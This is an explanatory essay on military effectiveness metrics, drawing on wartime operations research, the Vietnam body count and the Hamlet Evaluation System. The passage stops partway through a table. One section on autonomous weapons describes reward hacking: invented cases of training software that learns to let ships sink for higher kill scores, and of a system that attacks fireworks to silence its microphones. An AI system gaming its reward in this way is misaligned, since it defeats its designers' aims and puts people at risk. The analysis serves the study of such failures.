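# Military effectiveness metrics and the objectives of autonomous combat systems

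## How a commander's aim becomes a number

Military effectiveness metrics are the counts, rates and ratings that armed forces use to judge whether an operation is working. Some are simple counts, such as sorties (single flights by single aircraft), tonnes of supplies or enemy dead. Others rate things that are harder to observe, such as a government's control of a district. Staffs report these metrics to commanders, who use them to decide where to send troops and money, and careers sometimes depend on them. Much of the modern practice grew out of the Second World War, when British and American forces recruited scientists to study operations with statistics, a field that became known as operations research. A notorious example is the body count, the tally of enemy dead that American commanders used to judge progress in Vietnam.

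An autonomous combat system is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Its developers, like a military staff, have to turn someone's aim into numbers, and in some systems those numbers directly affect how the weapon behaves.

### From purpose to score

A commander first puts an aim into words as the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. Suppose an admiral in 1942 writes: "Get enough cargo into British ports to keep the country fighting through the winter. The convoys matter more than the submarines." An escort captain who sights a distant U-boat may have no order for that situation, but can infer from this statement that the escort should stay with the merchant ships.

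A commander's purpose might be to have enough cargo to keep fighting, but nobody can report that at the end of a week. So the staff turns the purpose into an objective, such as losing fewer ships, and the objective into tasks, such as air patrols. It then chooses indicators for each task. An indicator is anything the staff counts or rates to judge progress. Somebody then combines the indicators into a score so that a commander can compare different uses of aircraft. An indicator that stands in for an aim nobody can measure directly is called a proxy.

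The physicist Philip Morse and the chemist George Kimball, who had worked on such problems for the US Navy, gave an unusually complete example in *Methods of operations research* (1951). They compared four uses of aircraft flying from Britain against U-boats in the last six months of 1942, measuring each by the number of merchant ships it saved.

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties | Basis of the figure |
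|---|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 | losses of threatened convoys with and without air escort |
| Escorting every convoy all the time | about 3 | the same, given that U-boats threatened convoys about a tenth of the time |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 | submarines sunk and delayed, converted into ships |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 | 15 U-boat months lost to damage, at 0.8 ship a month, for 1,100 sorties |

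Each step from the commander's purpose to this table leaves something out. The objective omits the cargo, which was part of the purpose, so a ship full of grain counts the same as an empty one, and a convoy that never leaves harbour has a perfect record because it loses no ships. The choice of task then depends on the belief that harassing submarines in the Bay, far from any convoy, will save ships in mid-Atlantic. That belief may be right, but counting patrols cannot confirm it.

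Turning a task into an indicator means dropping or estimating whatever nobody can observe. Aircrews could count their sightings, about six per hundred sorties, but the analysts had to estimate the time that submarines lost in getting through the Bay, which they put at one U-boat month per hundred sorties.

The final arithmetic is where a reader of the finished table is most easily misled. Patrols in the Bay sank about half a submarine per hundred sorties. Morse and Kimball valued a sunk submarine at either eight ships, based on an average life of ten months on patrol at 0.8 ship a month, or about six, based on the six months that the Germans needed to train a new crew. Half of each value, plus one ship for the delays, gives their estimate of four to five. But six months at 0.8 ship a month comes to 4.8 ships, and a month of delay to 0.8. Without rounding, the lower estimate is 3.2, barely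 above the figure of 3 for escorting everything. An officer who saw only "4 to 5" against "3" could not know that the ranking depended partly on rounding. Morse and Kimball did warn that the figures were only part of the material for a decision. Bombers, for instance, could raid the bases between other missions but could not escort convoys.

### Performance and effectiveness

Military doctrine distinguishes measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance shows whether a unit carried out its task, such as the number of sorties it flew. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the task brought the intended result, such as the number of ships that survived because of those sorties. In its handbook, CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for cooperation between armed forces and civilians, uses the first to check whether actions are going to plan and the second to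 check whether the force is on course to reach the intended new state of affairs in the time allowed. All four rows of the U-boat table show the same performance, a hundred sorties, but effectiveness ranges from one ship to thirty.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because CIMIC-COE defines a measure of effectiveness as a metric of a system's current state, which can change for many reasons. Sinkings in the Atlantic would also have fallen if the U-boats had moved to another ocean, and a staff that watched only the sinkings would have credited its own patrols with the drop.

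The current American manual deals with this by making cause a separate question. *Operation Assessment* (2026), from ALSSA, the centre that produces the US services' shared manuals, sets six questions for a staff: how the environment has changed, how effective the force's activities have been, what caused or prevented that effect, whether operations should change as a result, what risks and opportunities lie ahead, and what to do. For the question of cause, it recommends a "theory of change", a written account of why a task should bring about a result, and it cautions staffs against common biases when they assign credit. It also tells them to check incoming indicators for errors and to read each one alongside other indicators and professional judgement. Where progress is hard to measure, it tells them to sort their observations into categories with written standards.

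The services have wavered over how much the two terms help. The U.S. Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020), the previous edition of the same manual, dropped its detailed discussion of both measures on the ground that they are simply types of indicator. The 2026 edition brought back an appendix on them. The 2020 edition's reasoning had some merit, because staffs can label a number a measure of effectiveness and be wrong for a long time about what it tracks.

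### Guns on merchant ships

Morse and Kimball's best-known case is an example of this. Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious remedy was to put anti-aircraft guns and gun crews aboard, and the British did so on some ships. The programme was expensive, and the guns were needed in many other places. Experience also showed that a single gun, with the little training merchant crews could get, had very little chance of bringing down an attacker. The main argument for the guns was that the crews felt safer with them. The dispute lasted nearly a year.

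Analysts then examined the records of attacks and found that gunners had shot down the enemy aircraft in only about 4 per cent of them, which seemed to show that the guns were not worth having. On reflection, they decided that this was the wrong measure, because the guns were meant to protect the ships. The relevant comparison was between ships that fired a gun and ships that had no gun or did not fire. The results for low-level bombing attacks were as follows.

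| | Guns fired | No gun, or gun silent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bombs that hit | 8% | 13% |
| Share of attacked ships that sank | 10% | 25% |

Per hundred attacks, 25 ships sank without gunfire and 10 with it, so the guns saved 15 ships while destroying perhaps 4 aircraft. Nearly all the benefit came from pilots aiming worse under fire, so that their bombs fell into the sea even when their aircraft flew home unharmed. The risk of sinking fell by a factor of 2.5. Morse and Kimball reckoned that the guns more than paid for themselves at any factor above 2, and they found the same pattern in dive-bombing attacks. These results settled the dispute in favour of the guns.

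The analysis was observational, since nobody assigned ships at random to fire or hold fire. A ship caught by surprise would not have fired, and probably would not have turned to spoil the bomber's aim either, so some of the gap between 10 and 25 per cent may be due to surprise rather than guns.

A different complaint came from the RAND Corporation, the research institute that advised the US Air Force. Mood (1953), in *The Analysts' Bookshelf*, a mischievous review of the book, wondered how anyone could have decided the matter without knowing how often a ship came under attack. The point is easy to put in symbols. Let *a* be the number of attacks that an average ship suffers in a year, *V* the value of the ship and its cargo, and *C* the yearly cost of the gun and its crew. The gun pays for itself if

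*a* × (0.25 − 0.10) × *V* > *C*.

Morse and Kimball gave figures only for the bracket. If aircraft attack a ship once every two years, the gun saves 7.5 per cent of the ship's value annually; if they attack once every fifty years, it saves 0.3 per cent. Mood also asked what the same guns could have done elsewhere, and whether some other precaution would have protected the ships better. Morse read the review before publication and, by Mood's account, did not object. These are serious gaps in the case for spending the money, but they don't justify using the 4 per cent figure, which measured harm to aircraft when the purpose was to protect ships.

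Morse and Kimball did count the cost in their next example, and they reached the opposite conclusion. Some merchant ships carried nets on booms to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of the German electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-driven ones. Roughly 60 per cent of the torpedoes U-boats carried were electric and 40 per cent were air-driven, so a net would stop 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 per cent of the torpedoes that struck it. Since the net covered three-quarters of the ship, the overall protection was 44 per cent. This seemed a strong argument for nets, and about 600 ships received them.

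Operational records later showed that submarines had torpedoed 25 ships fitted with nets, 12 of which did not have them in use at the time. The analysts calculated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes, but that fitting them had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, not counting maintenance. They recommended that no more ships be fitted with nets. The 44 per cent figure may have been accurate for nets in the water, but it did not account for how often crews would use them.

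Choosing the measure was therefore a large part of the analyst's work. In 1951 a committee of American scientists that included Morse wrote in the National Research Council's *Operations Research* that the main contribution of such studies was very often to define a new measure of performance or to show the need for one. Practitioners continued to choose poor measures. In *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, Raisbeck (1979) collected examples, mostly his own, and concluded that he and many others had more often spent too little effort on the choice than too much. For air defence, which was also the merchant gunners' task, *Critique of Air Defense Measures of Effectiveness* compares the measures in use with whether the defence accomplishes its mission, and gives examples of the wrong conclusions that planners could draw from them.

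### Four ways a number fails

The 4 per cent figure was accurate, and no gunner had tried to raise it. Many military metrics have gone wrong in other ways, which need different remedies. If the British had kept scoring gun crews by aircraft shot down and given medals to the top scorers, four different things could have made the score unreliable.

- False reporting: the reported number does not match what happened. A crew claims a bomber that in fact flew home.
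- Gaming: people or machines change what they do so as to raise the number without serving the aim. Gunners hold their fire until a bomber is close enough for a likely kill, and let its pilot take aim in peace.
- Wrong measure: the number is accurate and ungamed but does not track the aim. Honest crews who fire at the right moment still show 4 per cent, and headquarters takes their guns away.
- Deception: the enemy manipulates what the observer or sensor sees, and so the number. A pilot trails smoke and drops towards the sea, and the crew logs a kill in good faith.

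Checking each claim against wreckage can expose false reports and faked crashes, but not gamed scores or wrong measures, because in those cases the stated number of aircraft really did go down. Within that limit, checking can work very well. Wartime analysts graded attacks on submarines by letter, and the total of the top two grades, which stood for a sunk submarine, came close to the enemy's actual losses. But that accuracy did not show whether sinking submarines was the best way to get cargo to Britain.

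Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes gaming in general terms. It holds that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody uses it as a target. A targeted measure can still be informative if people have no easier way to change it than by doing the real thing, so the popular version of the law, in which the measure ceases to be a good one at all, is too strong. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) repeats that version. But the milder version applies even to the better of the two gun measures. The comparison of 10 and 25 per cent came from records that nobody had kept for that purpose. Had the authorities rewarded captains for the share of attacks that their ships survived, every captain would have had a reason to log each distant aircraft as an attack. The law does not cover all four failures, however. A wrong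 measure misleads even if nobody is trying to raise it, and an enemy who fakes a crash may only be trying to escape.

### Where numbers enter an autonomous combat system

American policy separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether the weapon or a person picks the target. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses a target or a specific group of targets and then launches the weapon, which homes in. A person using an autonomous weapon activates it, and the weapon then finds and attacks a target that no one had designated.

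Such weapons predate the current debate about them. CAPTOR, a mine that the United States fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water, where it detected hostile submarines by sound and released a torpedo at one, but did not respond to surface ships. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, though a supervisor can override it. A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. The designs that CNAS describes compare sensor readings with a library of approved targets and do not attack if they find no match. Colijn and Podar argue that the precision advocates promise from autonomous weapons would require machine learning, and they may be right about newer designs.

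Only systems that learn by trial and error use a training reward, the number that gets the most attention in discussions of AI. Target priorities are more common, because something has to rank targets when several are in range. A designer who ranks a missile launcher above a lorry records a judgement about military value that may be out of date a month later.

The buyer also uses numbers to test the weapon. An evaluation criterion is the standard by which testers accept or reject a finished system. A traditional criterion for accuracy is circular error probable, the radius around the aiming point within which half of all shots fall. For American bombs over Germany in the Second World War, it was 3,300 feet. A weapon can do well by that criterion and still hit the wrong target. The American LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles, search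 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library. According to CNAS, its tests succeeded, but the Defense Department declined to field it because leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

Scoring an autonomous weapon's results after it is fielded is harder than scoring gunners on a ship, who can see the aircraft they fire at. Many of these weapons attack beyond their operators' line of sight and destroy themselves in the attack, so the evidence has to come from another sensor or a later visit to the site. The counts may then guide the next purchase, the next priority list or the next round of training, so a scoring mistake can affect the weapon's later design.

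In these weapons, the target library, the size of the search area and the permitted duration of the search act as constraints rather than quantities to maximise. The weapon may not cross these limits whatever the gain, whereas a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

### Reward functions and reward hacking

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning system a score for its actions. The system tries actions, usually in simulation, and training adjusts it towards those that scored higher. Morse and Kimball wrote that people learn a new weapon fastest if they get a score as soon as they act. Since operators in battle can seldom see the results of what they do, they added, instructors have to build a practice routine that supplies the score. Developers of weapons that learn have the same problem and solve it with a simulator. In both cases, the trainee gets no practice in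 anything the score leaves out.

Reward hacking is gaming by a trained system, which scores highly in a way its designers did not want. An invented example using the wartime figures shows how easily this can happen. Software learns in simulation to fire a ship's guns. It gains 1 point for each attacking aircraft destroyed and loses *p* points for each ship lost. If it fires early, the enemy loses 4 aircraft and the defenders lose 10 ships in a hundred attacks, so the score is 4 − 10*p*. Suppose that waiting for a close shot brings down 20 aircraft but leaves the pilots' aim undisturbed, so that 25 ships sink. The score is then 20 − 25*p*.

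With *p* = 1 the scores are −6 for firing early and −5 for waiting, so training favours waiting and 15 more ships are lost. With *p* = 2 the scores are −16 and −30, and training favours firing early. The preference switches at *p* = 16/15, or about 1.07. The designers in this example included a penalty for losing ships but set it slightly too low. A report that counted only aircraft destroyed would have shown a fivefold improvement.

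Colijn and Podar offer a more extreme scenario, also invented, in which commanders want a system to suppress the enemy and score it by how little gunfire its microphones detect. It begins to attack construction sites and fireworks, since silencing them also improves the score. Neither story is evidence that a real weapon has behaved this way. For evidence, one has to look at experiments on agents trained in simulated combat. A human gunner under a bad scoring rule still knows what the guns are for and may act on that knowledge even if it means fewer medals, but software that has learned only from the reward has no other source from which to learn the aim in the admiral's two sentences.

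## The body count in Vietnam

Many American officers in Vietnam reported counts of enemy dead that they thought were worthless, and some sent men out to increase the numbers. The body count now has such a bad reputation that people tend to confuse two criticisms of it, that the number was false and that relying on it lost the war. There is strong evidence that individual units reported false counts, but surprisingly weak evidence that the total for the whole country was false. The second criticism is mostly wrong, although the count did a great deal of harm.

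### The crossover point

The Americans were fighting North Vietnam's regular army and the southern insurgents they called the Viet Cong. The war had no front line to show who was winning, and Washington never permitted a large ground invasion of Laos or North Vietnam. As Moïse (2024) explains in *The War in Numbers*, the military therefore placed much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing or disabling enemy soldiers in the South faster than new ones could arrive.

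Attrition was one of several American aims in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. In February 1966 the secretaries of defense and state met him in Honolulu and gave him goals for the year. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), the goals included bringing more of the population into secure areas and pacifying important districts, which meant restoring the government's authority there. But Westmoreland saw the work as a sequence that began with attrition.

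Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, describes the strategy as resting on a basic equation. Let *S* be the enemy's strength in the South, *R* the number of soldiers he adds in a month and *L* the number he loses. Then

*S* (next month) = *S* (this month) + *R* − *L*.

The crossover point is when *L* first exceeds *R* and the enemy force begins to shrink. Reaching it would not have ended the war. In mid-1967 the official American estimate of enemy strength was 297,000. A force of that size losing 2,000 more men a month than it gained would take over twelve years to disappear, so the strategy also required the enemy's leaders to recognize the decline and give up early.

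American troops could observe only part of *L* and almost none of *R*. Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Phillip Davidson, later explained, in a line quoted by Daddis, "To obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted." MACV added to this count an estimate of the men who would later die of their wounds or never fight again. The estimate was 28 men for every hundred known dead, rising to 35 by 1967. At the later rate, reporting a hundred deaths that had not happened added 135 men to the enemy's estimated losses.

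In principle, the equation could be used to check the body count. If *S* was rising, then *R* was larger than *L*, however many bodies the units reported. But Moïse describes how MACV's commanders put pressure on the estimate of *S* too. Two parts of it, for guerrillas and for political workers, stayed the same to the last digit for well over a year because hardly anyone had studied them. In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the figure for political workers and raise those for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about the press, Congress and the president, blocked the change. That summer even the lowest figures that analysts could defend gave a total well over 400,000. Davidson, who had replaced McChristian, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total higher than the one already given to the press. In October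 MACV left the militias and political workers out, and the total fell to 235,852.

Pressure to report lower numbers also affected the figures for regular troops. Davidson had told his staff in August that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that this reflected the enemy's true state. At the end of January 1968, when the communists launched the Tet Offensive, MACV put North Vietnamese units in the South at 55,744 men. By July it was admitting that they had contained 93,501 men in January, two-thirds more than it had reported. Moïse thinks an honest estimate might have led people to take warnings of the offensive more seriously.

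### How a unit made its count

After a fight, platoons and companies counted the bodies they could find, and their commanders passed a figure up to battalion, brigade, division and finally MACV. Even an honest count was approximate, and Daddis lists double-counting, guesses about possible kills and difficult terrain among the sources of error. The enemy often carried away their dead, and troops could rarely inspect an area that aircraft or artillery had bombarded.

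Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the coalition forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, described how commanders filled the gap. After a battle, callers on the radio would ask for his body count, and he would say he did not know it. "Well, make one up," they would reply. "We have to report a body count." Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them. MACV's supplement then raised the figure to about 340.

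Superiors judged officers by the same body counts that those officers reported. Askonas argues that the count would have remained a valuable measure if MACV could have collected it in secret. Officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months, after which a superior rated them in an efficiency report that weighed heavily in promotion decisions. Building roads or winning support for the government took much longer, so any visible results would appear under an officer's successor, whereas aggressive patrolling could produce bodies within a week. According to Askonas, the count was the one metric that a unit commander could reliably affect.

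Something similar had already happened at sea, with a count that did not involve deaths. Moïse cites a Vietnamese naval officer who commanded coastal patrols in 1964. His American advisers began to judge the patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month, so the crews went where there were the most boats and avoided waters where they were more likely to find the enemy. They could raise their totals this way without falsifying any reports.

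The body count encouraged both false reporting and gaming. Schwarzkopf's figure of 250 was a false report. A commander who sent out an unnecessary patrol in the hope of a few more kills was gaming the count, even if the number he reported was accurate.

### The evidence from officers

Memoirs and anecdotes may reflect the views of only a few bitter men, but two larger inquiries surveyed officers more systematically, one during the war and one soon after American troops left.

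In April 1970 Westmoreland, by then the Army's Chief of Staff, ordered a study of the officer corps, and the US Army War College delivered its *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) ten weeks later. The study used questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also took part in group discussions. Four teams visited six posts, and the War College debriefed each team separately so that it would not pick up the others' impressions. The sample was not representative, as the War College made clear, and leaned towards well-educated officers with above-average ratings, whom the existing system had treated well.

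The body count provoked some of the strongest reactions that one team met, particularly among young combat officers just back from Vietnam. "Nobody out there believes the body count," the team reported. Officers described daily quotas and brigade commanders who sent counts back to be rechecked and raised. One officer had nearly fought an adviser to the South Vietnamese army over a severed arm, because whoever got the arm got credit for the body. After newspapers exposed the massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers had killed hundreds of villagers, some units kept rifles captured in one action to lay beside unarmed bodies in the next.

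These stories are the discussion leaders' second-hand recollections and can't show how common such practices were. The questionnaires give a better idea of scale, but only for distorted reporting in general, which was the most frequent theme in the officers' written comments and appeared in 189 of the 415 responses. The officers cited the efficiency report most often. They also complained about falsified figures for soldiers absent without leave, aircraft fit to fly and unit readiness. Officers could falsify all of these away from combat, so the problem extended well beyond the difficulty of counting bodies in a jungle.

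The War College could not tell whether the misuse of statistics led to dishonest reports or whether inexperienced commanders who moved on too quickly caused both. It called statistics a crutch for a commander who had not been in command long enough to judge his unit any other way. Many of the officers it questioned accepted statistics as legitimate tools and objected only to their misuse.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, ran operations analysis at MACV in 1966 and 1967 before he became a political scientist. As Jones (2026) recounts, he sent a 60-item questionnaire in 1974 to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity, and 64 per cent replied. Of those, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy dead with one's own, a misleading way to estimate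 progress.

The percentages are uncertain. About 111 generals replied, and about 68 of them chose "often inflated". The true share among all the generals surveyed could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if every general who did not reply would have disagreed, to 75 per cent, if they all would have agreed. The generals also answered after the last American combat troops had left, when some might have been glad to blame the reporting system for a disappointing war. We also cannot infer from "often inflated" how large the inflation was.

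Even so, these men had little to gain by admitting that reports from their own commands were false. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general's comment that "Many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief," meaning their removal from command. Another general shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. Kinnard kept his promise of anonymity when Westmoreland repeatedly telephoned him to ask who had made a particular remark. He also hired lawyers to resist a court subpoena for the questionnaires during Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS.

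### Operation Speedy Express

The worst case on record is Speedy Express, a campaign that the 9th Infantry Division fought in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969 under Major General Julian Ewell. The delta had nearly six million inhabitants. Turse (2008), in *A My Lai a Month*, writes that State Department officials had worried about sending large numbers of American troops there because they doubted that anyone could limit the civilian deaths. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but only 748 weapons seized.

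The number of captured weapons cast doubt on the campaign's body count. Moïse notes that weapons had long been the more reliable of the two counts, because soldiers could invent a body over the radio more easily than a captured rifle. The 9th Division reported between fourteen and fifteen dead for every weapon it recovered. According to a memoir by David Hackworth, who commanded one of its battalions, the division had the lowest ratio of weapons to kills in Vietnam. Hackworth added that Ewell's deputy, Ira Hunt, left this out when he recommended a citation based on an enormous kill ratio.

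Two Newsweek reporters, Kevin Buckley and Alexander Shimkin, spent months investigating the discrepancy, interviewing officials and survivors and going through civilian hospital records. According to The Nation's *The Vietnam Exposé That Wasn’t*, they concluded that the guerrillas had not been short of weapons and that thousands of the dead were civilians. Newsweek printed a much shortened version of their story. The Army privately began its own inquiry. In a report quoted by The American Conservative, the inspector general found no way to determine the precise number of civilian casualties, but judged that a fairly solid case could be made for "several thousand (between 5,000 and 7,000)".

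The inspector general estimated that there were 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of them were deaths, and the division counted every one as an enemy soldier, civilians made up between 46 and 64 per cent of its 10,899 reported kills. Neither condition is certain, because casualties may include wounded people and some of the dead may never have entered the tally. Removing 5,000 to 7,000 people from the count still leaves between five and eight dead for each weapon captured, so either more civilians died than the inspector general thought, or the division invented some of its kills, or enemy soldiers recovered many of their weapons.

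Turse, who combined the old interviews with new ones, attributes the deaths to command policy. He argues that the division, in pursuit of a high body count, turned large parts of the Delta into free-fire zones, where troops could shoot at almost anyone. Hackworth, as Turse quotes him, blamed Ewell and Hunt's drive "to have the highest count in the land". Hackworth was not a neutral witness, because a sergeant whose letters first reported the killings to the Army had served in his battalion. Heavy firepower in a crowded delta would also have killed many civilians under any scoring system. Still, the sergeant, Hackworth and the reporters all described pressure for a high count, and the weapons figures are consistent with their accounts.

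After the war, Ewell defended the use of body counts. In their book, quoted in Truthdig's *Mortal Sins of Omission*, he and Hunt acknowledged the criticism that their obsession with the count was "either basically wrong or else led to undesirable practices".

If the accounts of Speedy Express are right, soldiers reported dead farmers as guerrillas, and commanders loosened the rules of fire because farmers counted the same as guerrillas. In that case, the body count was inaccurate and also changed how troops behaved. An auditor who checked each body could have corrected the count, but only after the farmers had been killed.

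### Was the total wrong?

Askonas, who draws largely on Daddis's research, argues that American estimates of enemy dead were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent nationally, and that the serious inaccuracies arose in the field. Westmoreland did not rely on the body count alone. By Askonas's count, MACV collected more than 180 metrics, and its computers in Saigon ran day and night. One of its systems rated the security of individual hamlets.

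Moïse also thinks the total may have been about right, but for a different reason. He writes that officers exaggerated wildly but also missed many deaths from bombardment, from disease and in fights where the enemy removed the bodies. The two errors roughly cancelled out, and the missed deaths may have been the larger. The American claim is that hostile action killed 851,000 communist soldiers from 1965 to 1972. The Vietnamese government has since given its side's losses as 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. Moïse says only that the American and Vietnamese figures are not obviously inconsistent. The Vietnamese figures are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand and cover the whole war, so they cannot confirm an error as small as 15 or 20 per cent.

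The two historians disagree about where the accurate numbers came from. Askonas holds that artillery and bombing produced more of the counted dead than small patrols did, and that assessments of those attacks were cautious. Moïse holds that hardly anyone could count bodies after a bombardment. If Moïse is right, most deaths from bombardment went uncounted, and the total could be accurate only if false reports elsewhere made up the difference.

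Moïse's argument also implies that many of the reported bodies were false. He believes that American and South Vietnamese troops had a chance to see and count fewer than half of the communist dead. Suppose that 100 enemy soldiers die, at most 50 of the bodies can be counted, and the official total is still 100. A body count of 74 plus MACV's 35 per cent supplement gives that total, so at least 24 of the 74, about a third, must be civilians, duplicates or inventions. Moïse's premise is a judgement, not a measurement, but anyone who relies on it to defend the official total has to accept that roughly a third of the reported bodies were false.

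If one battalion's commander invented 250 bodies and another battalion's shells killed 250 men unseen, the errors would cancel in the national total, but both battalions' counts would be wrong. A general who compared battalions by their counts might have been comparing only how willing their commanders were to lie, and these comparisons affected promotions.

Even an error of 15 or 20 per cent, which could be acceptable in a history of the war, could make the count useless for judging whether Westmoreland's strategy had worked. The American claim for 1965 to 1972 averages about 8,900 deaths a month, so the error would be between 1,300 and 1,800. Near the crossover point, enemy losses and replacements are almost equal. If the enemy was replacing 8,000 men a month, an error of that size would determine whether his army appeared to be growing or shrinking.

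The 180 metrics show that Westmoreland was not obsessed with one number. But Daddis argues that MACV collected far more data than anyone analysed, and that its officers rarely connected a metric with an objective, partly because they never agreed on a strategy. The other 179 metrics would also have mattered little to a battalion commander if his own superior rated him on the body count.

### An enemy who could decline to fight

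Attrition would still have run into trouble if every count had been exact, as Operation Attleboro shows. In the autumn of 1966, American forces went looking for the Viet Cong's 9th Division in Tay Ninh province, near the Cambodian border. Eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions took part, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. The Americans reported 1,016 casualties in the enemy division, and the general in charge was very satisfied. But as Daddis recounts, the Viet Cong refused to fight after the first week of November. They withdrew towards Cambodia and came back quietly once the Americans had left, with their political hold on the province unbroken.

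Battle losses in the inequality can be written as *f* × *d*, where *f* is the number of fights in a month and *d* is the enemy's average loss in each. American firepower could raise *d* almost without limit, but the enemy had a great deal of control over *f*. When losses per fight rose too high, the enemy could fight less often and keep *f* × *d* below *R* while its units recovered. Its control over its losses was never complete, since bombing and disease also killed men who avoided battle. But a battle with a higher body count did not bring the crossover point any closer if the enemy fought little the following month.

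The communists could also choose to accept heavy losses. From late January to late June 1968 they fought almost continuously and suffered very heavy casualties. Moïse estimates that about twenty communist soldiers died for every American over the whole war. By the kill ratio, the United States was winning easily. But North Vietnam's leaders were willing to keep fighting despite such losses. Askonas thinks the real mistake in the American equation was failing to see both this and the enemy's control over his own losses.

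This is why better counting would probably not have saved the strategy. Daddis gives the failure of measurement more weight, arguing that it helped significantly to undermine the American war effort. He has a point about the countryside. He thinks the body count made sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands, but did little to show whether a village in the Mekong Delta was escaping the insurgents' influence. Askonas defends the count on similar grounds, as useful information about the war between large units. By that standard, the body count was the right measure for the war between large units, but Speedy Express applied it to the struggle for the villages.

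### What changed

General Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968, thought the security of the population was a better measure than the body count, but according to Daddis, he never revised MACV's metrics to match. He also gave Ewell a promotion and a larger command after Speedy Express, from which other officers could infer that the Army still valued high body counts. By 1972 the fighting had become more conventional, and the Americans were judging it more by the movement of battle lines.

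The War College recommended that commanders stay in post for a minimum period, and that a superior who removed one early should have to explain the decision in writing. It wanted to end the expectation that ambitious officers command both a battalion and a brigade, which had kept tours short. It proposed a trial in which peers would contribute to an officer's efficiency file, on the theory that an officer who deceives his superior rarely deceives his peers. It also suggested replacing numerical inspection scores with pass or fail, and removing statistical competition between units wherever possible. These changes would not have made bodies easier to count, but they were meant to give officers less reason to lie about the count and more time in post to face the consequences if they did.

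The Army restricted the study to official use until 1973. Forty-five years after its completion, Wong and Gerras, two professors at the same college, also examined dishonesty in the Army in *Lying to Ourselves, Part One*. They described an Army that still issued requirements whether or not its units could meet them all, and officers who had learned to report that their units had met them all.

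## The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967, while field units were still reporting body counts, the American mission in Saigon began rating the South Vietnamese government's control of the country's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) gave each hamlet a grade from A to E, or VC if the Viet Cong held it outright. Control of the countryside was much closer to the American aim than the number of enemy dead, and Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks the grades were probably more realistic than the body count. In 1970, military planners were using the grades to help choose where to bomb.

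### The advisers' grades

South Vietnamese officials already informally gave places letter ratings for security. According to *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan* (Bithorn, 2014), HES began as an attempt to systematize and computerize this practice. Each month the district adviser, an American officer posted alongside a South Vietnamese district chief, graded every hamlet in his district on 18 indicators, which ranged from Viet Cong attacks to schools, clinics and public works. Written guidelines described what each letter meant for each indicator, so that advisers in different provinces would use the same standard.

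A hamlet graded A had a working government and practically no Viet Cong. Hamlets graded B or C were reasonably secure. In hamlets graded D, the Viet Cong had a significant presence at night. They dominated hamlets graded E at night, and government programmes there achieved little even during the day.

Based on counts that Moïse gives, the national share of graded hamlets with an A, B or C rose from 40 per cent in January 1967 to 60 per cent in January 1969 and 81 per cent in January 1970. He accepts that the government gained a great deal of ground in 1969, but he describes two biases that pushed the grades up. Officers whose careers would benefit from good news could influence the grades, and often did. The government also left some hamlets off its lists because the Viet Cong controlled them completely, so nobody graded them.

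Another problem with the population figures is that emptying a Viet Cong hamlet raised the share of the population under government control, even if the government had not secured any more hamlets. In January 1967, 55 per cent of the people in graded hamlets lived in those graded A, B or C, although only 40 per cent of hamlets had those grades. This was partly because people had fled Viet Cong areas, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombs and shells.

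### How far other observers agreed

MACV wanted an outside test of the system, and the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a private research company, to do it. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) called their work a test of reliability, not validity, because they could compare an adviser's grades with other people's opinions, but nobody had a true measure of government control.

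The researchers visited 40 districts. In 28 of them, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers converted the answers into HES grades, scored an A as 5 and an E as 1, and averaged the scores for each hamlet. They correlated these averages with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation of 0 means they have no such relation.

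| Advisers' grades compared with | Security | Development | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Researchers' own ratings | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Villagers' answers | not calculated | not calculated | 0.07 |

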